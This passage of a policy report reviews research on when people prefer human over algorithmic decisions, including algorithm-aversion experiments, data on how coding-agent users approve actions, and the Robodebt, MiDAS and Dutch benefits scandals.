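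When choosing between a human and an algorithm, participants chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for jail decisions and 4.3 for loans. Better performance could offset this preference, and an algorithm was as likely to be chosen as an otherwise identical judge if the crime rate under its decisions was eight points lower. Participants had much the same priorities for humans and algorithms. They cared most about preventing crime or defaults, then about avoiding wrongful decisions against minorities, and then about avoiding those against white people.

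Respondents cared least about the gap between the two groups. In the jail scenario, eliminating a gap of 20 percentage points counted for about as much as reducing both groups' rates of wrongful detention by three points. But when asked directly, 26% named fairness as their top priority and only 20% named avoiding wrongful detention. They may have wanted to give a respectable answer, or may have supported fairness until it competed with something else. They also had to work out the gap themselves from the display, which may have led them to give it less weight, although people who took longer over the survey gave it no more.

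Bosri and colleagues also found that people were willing to put accuracy ahead of equal treatment. Asked to choose between a biased system that gave correct results, an unbiased one that made mistakes, or something in between, 80% favoured accuracy for prison terms and 68% for hiring. But the biased system in the example favoured brunettes. Few people have faced serious discrimination over their hair colour, so these figures may be a poor guide to how people would choose if the bias were racial.

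### Why the experiments disagree

Mistakes affected people's choice of decider by nearly the same amount in both conjoint experiments. In the jail scenario, lowering the wrongful detention rate by one percentage point for both groups raised a decider's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 percentage points. Among the job seekers, lowering the wrongful rejection rate by one percentage point had the same effect.

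The studies disagree about how strongly people prefer a human decision-maker. Job seekers chose systems in which AI decided alone 32% of the time those systems appeared. In a third of those appearances, the other option was also AI deciding alone, so job seekers had to choose one. Excluding those pairs implies that they chose a system with a human over AI alone about 77% of the time. Bansak and Paulson's participants chose the human about 54% of the time for jail decisions and 52% for loans. The participants in *Worse Than Human?* fall in between, choosing the human 62% of the time when the algorithm was no faster and offered no better terms.

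One explanation is that the job seekers imagined a system judging them, while the people considering bail imagined it judging someone else. An onlooker may fear becoming the victim of a released defendant but does not face the bail decision personally. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Bambauer and Risch also asked people about decisions affecting themselves, and their loan applicants were quite happy with an algorithm.

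Hiring may be a special case. It produced the widest gap between human and automated decisions in the study by Bosri and colleagues, perhaps because applicants expect an interviewer to notice qualities that are not on a CV. But that study also found a 26-point gap for mortgages, whereas Bansak and Paulson found only a small preference for human lenders. This may be because Bansak and Paulson told participants how well each decider performed. Without those figures, people may prefer a human partly because they guess that the human is more accurate.

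Participants may still make such guesses even when they are given figures. In the jail scenario, about 40% of the people who compared humans with algorithms believed that humans were both fairer and better at preventing crime in real life, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About a third believed that algorithms were better on both counts, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. If participants did not fully believe the stated figures, some of what looks like v is a belief about error rates.

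The alternatives to AI also differed, since job seekers could choose a human who used AI, while the human judges and bank managers appeared to work alone. This difference probably explains little, because people in *Humans versus machines* rated humans working alone and humans using AI equally. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask applicants and onlookers about the same hiring decision, with the same error rates, which neither experiment did.

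### What a hypothetical choice can show

All these surveys asked about hypothetical decisions. The experiments are good at showing which of several features matters more to participants, because the features each participant sees are assigned at random. They are much less reliable for predicting what people will do.

People may value an appeal less when they have to use it than they do in a survey, because a real one may mean gathering documents, waiting for weeks and being refused again. The job seekers also had to choose one system in every pair, even if they would have refused both. Their choices therefore show which system they disliked less, and 77% in favour of a human does not mean that 77% would reject an employer who had none.

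On a five-point scale, participants in a study by Wang and colleagues rated an employer's right to use AI in hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to such an employer at 3.24. People who need work may apply to companies whose methods they consider illegitimate, so receiving many applications does not prove that applicants accept a company's software.

People's choices also depended on which decision-maker they were first assigned. In *Worse Than Human?*, 62% of those first assigned to an algorithm stayed with it, and 58% of those first assigned to a human stayed with the human. Outside a survey, the deployer chooses the default. If Amira's bank makes software the default and lets customers ask for an officer, more of them will probably seem content with software than if the default were an officer and they had to ask for software.

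People's preferences can also change when real money is at stake. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide their earnings. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a registered experiment in which about 1,500 Americans will state how much better AI would have to perform before they would accept it as a judge or in an autonomous weapon. The experiment also includes a donation task with real money. Asking people for their threshold is more direct than inferring it from their choices between pairs of options, and it would also identify people for whom no improvement is enough.

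Bambauer and Risch's survey accidentally included a real automated decision. The software refused to pay participants who failed an attention check, and more than twenty of them wrote to the researchers to ask for a human to overrule it. They had a financial reason to try any available route, so this does not prove that they objected to the software on principle. But surveys that ask people to imagine a refusal may underestimate how much they would want a person to review a real one.

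## How do experience and unfair treatment change a person's view?

Most respondents in the surveys described so far answered once, about systems they had never dealt with. Their answers might have differed if they had already watched the software make mistakes, lost money because of it, read about it or used it every day. These experiences push people in different directions, and some change how people behave without changing what they think the rules should be.

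### Watching a system make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how successful real former students had been, using eight facts such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

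On average, people would have earned $1.78 with the model and $1.38 on their own. But those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who had seen only the model's forecasts, and 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own results did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves, although their mistakes were larger than the model's.

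Dietvorst and colleagues called this preference for a less accurate person "algorithm aversion". Across their five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In another task, predicting how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The first run of that task left some doubt about whether participants who had seen the model do better were also less likely to choose it, but a repeat with 1,036 people resolved this.

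As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, this work is about what happens after someone sees an algorithm err. People often cite it as proof that the public dislikes algorithms, but participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in the model than in themselves.

The result also seems to conflict with the survey experiments in which people favored the more accurate decider. People in those surveys saw error rates as summary figures, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw a model make mistakes one at a time, with forecasts that were off by an average of 23 places out of 100. A bank could therefore publish a very low error rate and still lose the trust of a customer who has seen three bad refusals.

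Most of these participants were choosing a tool for their own use, while Amira is the person the bank's tool is judging. The fourth study comes closest to her position, since people in it chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model err put them off it too, but they seemed more willing to choose it over a stranger's forecasts than the earlier participants had been to choose it over their own. Some of the aversion may therefore be reluctance to be replaced, which a loan officer might feel but an applicant would not.

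### A little control, and what later studies found

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a remedy in three more studies with paid forecasting tasks, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in a journal in 2018). People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Adjusting a good forecast can make it worse, but someone who adjusts it by a few points will usually do better than someone who ignores it.

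For a decision subject, the nearest equivalent might be a chance to correct a fact or add a statement before the software decides, though the experiments did not test this. If a small amount of control is enough to make people comfortable, a deployer could reduce requests for a human just by offering a text box that barely affects the score.

Later research has narrowed the original claim. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* describes a preregistered study, in which the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. They created the conditions they thought most likely to produce aversion, but participants relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This does not contradict the 2015 result, because taking advice is less of a commitment than handing over a decision. But it shows that people do not always avoid an algorithm they know is imperfect.

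How much a mistake puts people off an algorithm seems to depend on how obvious it is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports four experiments in which people avoided an algorithm more after a mistake that anyone could spot than after one that was equally wrong but harder to notice. In the two experiments that tested it, people responded in much the same way to another person who made the same blatant mistake. This is a problem for systems whose mistakes are rare but strange. If software rejects a surgeon's job application because it misread "theatre" as acting experience, the employer may lose more trust than it would from a dozen debatable rejections.

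What people are used to also affects how they judge a mistake. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), participants read about either an admissions officer or an algorithm that had to identify 30 former applicants who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. They rated how serious and worrying this was, from 1 to 6. When they read that colleges normally used officers, they rated the algorithm's failure 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When they read that colleges normally used algorithms, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60.

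The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because people became harsher towards the officer. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people may become less forgiving of human mistakes and ask for a person less often as software becomes the usual way to screen applicants. But the participants only read a story in which the algorithm had been in use for ten years, which is weak evidence of how people would react after living with one for that long.

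People may also forgive a person because they expect the person to learn. An officer who wrongly refused Amira in March might do better in April, whereas a fixed formula will make the same mistake again. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 905 people in which the preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved over time. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people used an algorithm more when it was labelled as one that learns. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may therefore be a reasonable guess about who will repeat a mistake. Such a label can inform that guess, but it can also be used to mislead people, since a system can learn and still be wrong about the same people.

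### Unwelcome decisions and unfair ones

If the bank refuses Amira a loan because she cannot afford the repayments, the decision is unwelcome, and it is also unfair if the bank lends to someone with identical finances. A person may demand that a human decide in either case, but only the unfair refusal gives an outsider a reason to think that something went wrong.

In practice people mix the two, and they also mean several things by "fair". Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* and distinguished between fairness in who gets what, in the procedure, in the information people receive, and in how the system treats them personally. An applicant could accept that a refusal was correct and still object that nobody would explain it.

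Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), who studied decisions about employees, argue that people object even to an algorithm's correct decisions because they feel it reduces them to numbers and leaves out whatever does not fit, such as the circumstances behind a bad month. People therefore consider the procedure less fair than a person's, even when the decision is identical. MIT Sloan reports that a meta-analysis of research on attitudes to AI similarly found that people tend to prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to them.

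Removing bias from the software would not answer this complaint, because an unbiased formula can still leave out the bad month. Replacing the software with a person might not either. In experiments by Dietvorst and Bartels that Chicago Booth describes, participants also disliked human decision-makers who simply weighed costs against benefits when choosing which medicines an insurer should cover, though they trusted them more than an algorithm. Participants partly wanted a different way of deciding, which they expected a human to provide.

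### Choosing the algorithm and liking it less

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports the experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which 64% of participants let an algorithm decide their earnings. Participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them, and each participant chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. The person had nothing to gain from the decision. The algorithm followed patterns in what 506 people in an earlier survey had considered fair.

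Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose the algorithm when they feared a biased human. In one version of the experiment, the human decider could see which of two paintings each participant preferred, and so could favour people with the same taste. Almost the same share of participants chose the algorithm whether or not the decider had this information, and whether the bias would have helped or hurt them made no difference.

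After seeing the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than machine decisions for both fairness and satisfaction on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for what had been decided. A deployer therefore cannot assume that people who choose a machine will be as happy with its decisions as they would be with a person's.

The experiment also helps to distinguish unfair decisions from unwelcome ones. Some redistributions did not follow any recognisable principle of fairness, such as equal shares or rewarding effort. These lowered fairness ratings by 1.38 points and satisfaction by 0.78, and people reacted just as badly when a human had made the decision. But fairness ratings did not reliably change when a decision followed a principle the participant did not share.

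Self-interest also affected fairness ratings, which were 0.90 points lower when people lost tokens overall. Weak evidence suggested that a loss reduced satisfaction more when a human had imposed it, enough to cancel the human's advantage. The algorithm was inconsistent in 13% of its decisions and the humans in only 3%, so a better-designed algorithm would have given people less to complain about.

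Participants made all their choices before they saw any results, so the experiment cannot show whether someone who has just received an unfair decision from an algorithm will ask for a person next time.

### After a rejection

A larger experiment came closer to answering that. In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1,502 of them completed all three stages. The workers could apply for a task that paid $3 instead of $1. The researchers then told some that they had got it and others that they were less suitable. They told half that an algorithm had decided and half that a member of staff had. The researchers had actually assigned the outcomes at random, and everyone did the same work.

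Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort than those assigned by a person. But several days later they were no more opposed than the others to governments using algorithms instead of officials, for example to grant parole or allocate food stamps. This was true even of workers the algorithm had rejected, and it remained true when the researchers accounted for which workers had noticed whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

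The workers' complaints suggest one reason. Someone rejected by the algorithm objected that it did not know them personally and could not tell how they would perform, and someone rejected by "Danielle" objected that she had no idea who they were or what they could do. Software may make people feel reduced to numbers, as Newman and colleagues argue, but a hurried manager can evidently make them feel much the same way.

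The stakes were only $2, and the workers had a reason for the rejection, even if it was false. Losing a home or a livelihood might affect people's views far more. Public scandals may also change views where a private disappointment does not, because they show people that others suffered the same treatment. In the conjoint experiment, job seekers' preferences likewise differed little by prior experience.

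The participants in *Worse Than Human?* who asked for a human after software refused to pay them might also have asked for a different person if a human had refused them. To find out, researchers would need to have a human refuse some participants and count how many asked for someone else.

### Reading about AI

The experiment with online workers also tested the effect of information. Every worker read eight short comments by experts and rated their tone. Some read mostly favourable comments about AI, some mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked for their views on algorithms in government.

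Workers who read the favourable comments were more supportive than those who read about fashion. The average shift was small, but larger for some decisions. Support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher after favourable comments and 8 points lower after unfavourable ones. People who started out sceptical of AI also became more supportive, so the comments did not only reinforce existing beliefs.

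They had little effect on views about decisions to punish individuals, such as whether to grant parole. Support for algorithms was already lowest for these decisions. This fits evidence from other surveys that people are especially reluctant to let machines punish, and suggests that a public information campaign would move the threshold mainly for decisions about services and resources.

The workers also said which comment had persuaded them most. Among those who read favourable comments, 26% named one about AI's accuracy, while only 7% named one saying that machines are more consistent than tired or emotional people, which is Sunstein's argument about noise. Among those who read unfavourable comments, about a quarter named one about racial discrimination, and nearly as many named one about using group data to make decisions about individuals, which is close to Binns's objection.

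The effect lasted at least four to seven days, and nobody measured it after that. It may have been easier to produce in early 2023, when only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT. Eight comments may have less effect on people who have since formed firm views.

### Using an agent every day

People who work with AI agents decide many times a day whether a person needs to approve the next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off.

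Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's instructions), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

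Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner checks each step in advance and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user moves from constitutive to corrective involvement. Someone who approves 200 commands without reading them has less control than someone who watches the work and stops it twice.

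The approvals that users gave up may have provided little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. They seem to have paid more attention when the question was larger and came up less often. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

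Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment, where a mistake would not make them lose their own files. Still, that does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session, which is what one would expect from people who have clicked "approve" fifty times.

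More interruptions do not prove that experienced users are watching closely. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Some of the rise may also come from users who have turned off approvals, since they can no longer stop a bad action by refusing a request and have to interrupt.

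### Trust that grows for the wrong reasons

People who use an automated system every day learn about its common mistakes but very little about its rare ones. If an agent did something disastrous once in every 2,000 sessions, about 69% of people who had used it 750 times would never have seen it happen. It would be reasonable for them to trust it more based on their experience, but that trust would be a poor guide to the risk.

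Programmers find out fairly soon whether most of their code works. A loan officer who comes to trust the bank's software gets worse feedback, because the applicants it wrongly refuses never get to repay a loan. The officer also loses little if that trust is misplaced, while Amira loses her van. Evidence that experienced users delegate more is therefore weak support for letting software make decisions about other people.

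Anthropic's figures also do not show that experience itself made users more trusting. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to hand over control from the start, and people who tried the agent and distrusted it had probably stopped using it.

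Trust will be harder to measure this way in future, because in August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated checker the default for most individual and team subscribers. A user who never approves an action may just not have changed the settings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Minutes, days and months

The best-established of these effects is that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, especially obvious ones. Several teams have found this in different tasks. Whether people punish machines more than humans for the same mistake is less settled, because it depends on how obvious the mistake is and which decider people regard as normal. There is also good evidence that a small amount of control makes forecasters willing to use an algorithm again, but this effect is not well supported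 for the people whom the forecasts are about.

There is less evidence on unfair treatment. Inconsistent decisions clearly upset people, whoever makes them, but there is little evidence that one bad automated decision creates a lasting demand for human judges. The evidence here on the effect of information comes from only one experiment, though it was well designed. Heavy users of coding agents approve fewer individual actions, but it is unknown how much of that comes from experience.

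Few of these studies followed the same people for long. Dietvorst's laboratory experiments took about 20 minutes. The study of online workers questioned the same people before and after, but finished within ten days of the first survey. Anthropic's data cover months, but the published curves compare users with different levels of experience and don't show how each person changed. A bank or an employment agency could do better by asking all applicants, including those it turns down, the same questions before they apply, after they get an answer, and a year later.

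## How has harm to people changed institutions' rules?

One bad automated decision may do little to change a person's views, but a government usually has to answer for wronging tens of thousands of people in the same way. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each used software to find people who had received too much public money, and each wrongly accused huge numbers of people. Courts and official inquiries have since established much of what happened, including what the people in the process did.

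### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. It automatically compared what people had told Centrelink, the welfare agency, with tax office data and sent letters demanding thousands of dollars, according to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt*.

The scheme's central flaw was income averaging. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax record shows only the annual total, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

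Before Robodebt, a Centrelink officer would look into a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. The new scheme shifted that work, and the burden of proof, from the government to the recipients, some of whom had left the job years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the averaged figure became their debt.

When a class action over Australia's Robodebt scheme ended in 2021, the Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

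The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later refunded the money. After the commission reported in July 2023, ministers accepted all 56 of its recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the response included more staff. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government also promised money to develop a legal framework for automated decisions.

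Three years later there was still no such law. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as Australia's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had made no commitment to such safeguards, and a private member's bill has little chance of passing without government support. Chaney's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) warns that staff have little power to override new tools in aged care and disability support.

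IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. An officer who rang the student's employer would have found the answer in minutes. But averaging was just as unlawful when an officer did it by hand, and government lawyers had warned about it in 2014, before the scheme began. The people who could have stopped Robodebt were the senior officials and ministers who chose the rule.

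People also reviewed some of the debts afterwards, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal against those decisions, but it kept sending letters to everyone else. Huq feared much the same about individual appeals, which can help one person and leave the system unchanged. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) raises the further problem of how citizens would discover that automation might be to blame.

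Officers would have done less harm, if only because they were slower. Centrelink had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and Robodebt at its height started about that many reviews every week.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and automatically determined whether a mismatch was fraud. Its error was very like Robodebt's. According to a summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, MiDAS found fraud whenever a claimant reported no income for any week of a quarter in which they had earned something.

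According to the same summary, no person took part in the finding. MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account and treated certain answers, or no answer, as grounds for a fraud finding. Many of the people it was sent to had stopped claiming and had little reason to log in.

Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state collected it from people's wages and tax refunds.

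The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the cases that a person had handled.

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

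Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%, but that figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Neither figure means that the claimants had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, so the software had often mistaken a real overpayment for fraud.

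The review also provides a rare measure of how few people appeal wrong findings. About 44,000 of the unappealed findings were wrong. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, so even if all of those findings were also wrong, people had appealed only about one wrong finding in ten. That matches the lower of the two rates in the earlier disability payments example, where waiting for people to complain left most of the harm uncorrected.

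Cases that went to an investigator had roughly half the error rate of the others, but nobody assigned them at random, and they may have been easier or more obviously fraudulent. Their 44% reversal rate was also very high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains much of it. By then, reviewers had gone through 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, staff had followed an agency rule of averaging the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which the federal Department of Labor later disallowed. Excluding those reversals, reviewers reversed only about 20% of the cases.

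Another 15% of the reversals happened because a reviewer reached the claimant and learned something new. A person who had reached the claimant at the start would have prevented these mistakes, whatever the rule on wages.

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in August 2015, after its staff noticed that the software was finding fraud too often. The next month, a federal official told the agency's director that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. The director disputed this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the software's decision trees for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice.

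Michigan then changed its law. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) bars the agency from basing a fraud finding solely on a computer-identified discrepancy. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The act also bans using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits, and for later claims it requires weekly wage information from the employer before the agency can find fraud over unreported earnings. The act therefore changed how the agency assesses earnings as well as who decides whether fraud occurred, and the reversal figures suggest that claimants needed both changes.

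In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action (State of Michigan, 2022), but holding individuals responsible proved harder. Two supervisors won immunity in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The judges reasoned that *Goldberg v. Kelly* protects people whose current payments are about to stop, whereas the four remaining claimants had lost money only months or years after a notice that they could appeal.

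### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used software to choose which applications for childcare benefit to investigate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the software learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

Officials took part in these cases throughout. They examined the applications that the model rated as most risky, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they received no explanation of why an application had scored so highly. They then applied a harsh rule under which a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, or could not document it, might have to return a whole year's benefit. Other officials kept a blacklist of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters. An anonymous tip could be enough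 to put a person on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*.

Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud and demands for thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Some went to court, but the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, sided with the tax office and did not abandon the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

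A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 on what it called unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. By then, parliament had added a hardship clause to the benefits law so that officials could reduce a demand that was out of proportion to the mistake. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, because the tax office had used dual-nationality data it did not need. None of this created a rule that a person must decide, which would have made little sense because people had been making the decisions all along.

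The authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

Of the three scandals, this one gives the strongest reason to doubt that a human decision would have been enough. The model made people with a second nationality more likely to be suspected, and officials and then judges treated the suspicion as reasonable. A person with more discretion might have excused a parent's missing receipt, but the officials had very little, and those who judged whole groups of parents to be probable cheats showed no sign of wanting more.

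### SyRI

A separate Dutch system, SyRI, reached court before the childcare scandal brought down the government. It linked data from the tax office, benefit agencies, municipalities and other bodies, and compared the result with a secret risk model. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives examples of its indicators, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year. The ministry for social affairs examined the suspicious cases and could send a risk report to the participating bodies, which had to investigate before imposing any penalty.

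Campaign groups argued that this was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because merely having staff remove false positives before a report went out was not meaningful human involvement. The Hague District Court (2020) left that question open in its February judgment, but held that a report significantly affected a person's private life even though it could not be the sole basis for a penalty. A report could stay on the register for two years without the person knowing.

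The court struck down the SyRI legislation for breaching the right to private life, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. It also noted a risk of bias, since the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that the ruling has limited effect on other systems and that a more transparent system might survive.

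An investigator at the end of the process would not have resolved the court's objection, because the state had already searched the private records of everyone in the neighbourhood by the time the investigator opened a file.

### What it costs to make people decide

Slow decisions hurt people too, although these scandals are a good argument for them. Suppose an agency's caseworkers can decide 1,000 claims a day and 1,500 arrive. After 60 working days, 30,000 claims are waiting, and someone who applies that day will wait six weeks for an answer. The U.S. Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that, of the approximately nine million people who appealed disability benefit decisions between 2008 and 2019, 109,725 died while waiting for a final decision. Most would presumably have died anyway, but those with valid claims died before receiving the money.

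Michigan faced this pressure during the pandemic, when unemployment claims reached record levels. Lawmakers from both parties urged the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to pay people quickly, according to the agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that state auditors later found the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some from people in prison.

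Automation does not always shorten waits. Bridge Michigan reported that MiDAS delayed pandemic claims by flagging possible problems. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 while MiDAS was still deciding fraud cases alone. The backlog included other kinds of appeal, but software that quickly makes false accusations creates more work for people.

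Deciding can also harm the person who does it. Content moderators decide whether a platform should remove posts that users or software have flagged. Some spend their shifts watching beheadings and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

TikTok has used the harm to moderators from distressing videos to justify automation. In July 2021 it announced that software would start removing some videos as users uploaded them, without waiting for its safety team. The software would cover the categories where TikTok considered it most accurate, such as nudity and graphic violence. The company put the false positive rate at 5%. It hoped that moderators would see fewer distressing videos and have more time for posts that depend on context, such as bullying.

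If that means one removal in 20 was a mistake, then for every million videos the software removed, 50,000 were removed wrongly and moderators didn't have to watch 950,000 that broke the rules. In the earlier formula, c has to include the harm to the moderator as well as the wage. Automatic removal then seems reasonable for a dance video, which TikTok can restore the next day, but much harder to justify for footage of a war crime, which might be the only evidence. The argument that automation protects moderators is also convenient for a company that saves money by employing fewer people. In 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it gave more of the work to AI.

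A benefits office can't use this reasoning as easily, because reading payslips is dull but rarely traumatic, and a wrong decision hurts the claimant most.

### Do rules tighten after scandals and loosen when costs are felt?

All three governments made changes, but only Michigan passed a law requiring a person to make the decision. Australia hired staff and postponed legislation. The Dutch changes gave officials more discretion to be lenient and punished the misuse of data. Michigan may have legislated sooner because a federal regulator had already told the state that its practice was illegal, while no higher authority had that power over benefits in Australia or the Netherlands.

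There is also some evidence of movement away from human decisions. Governments built both Robodebt and MiDAS partly to save money, so the cost of human decisions contributed to the harm. More recently, Britain relaxed its general rule and Colorado narrowed its law. But Colorado acted before the original law had taken effect, so businesses were complaining about expected costs.

Michigan's experience in the pandemic suggests that a government can loosen the rules for one kind of decision and keep them strict for another. Lawmakers wanted the agency to pay people faster, and because the 2016 law restricts findings of fraud, the agency could speed up payments without letting software accuse anyone. The state can try to recover money it pays by mistake, but a family wrongly accused of fraud may lose its wages.

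These three cases cannot show how often harm leads institutions to change their rules. They were included because they became scandals, and all three concern benefits in wealthy democracies where claimants could sue and journalists could investigate. Elections also mattered, since the Australian government that set up the royal commission had replaced the one that ran Robodebt. A proper test would start with a list of automated benefit systems from a single year, such as 2015, including those that worked well and those whose mistakes nobody noticed, and track what happened to each system's rules.

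## Which groups draw the line in different places?

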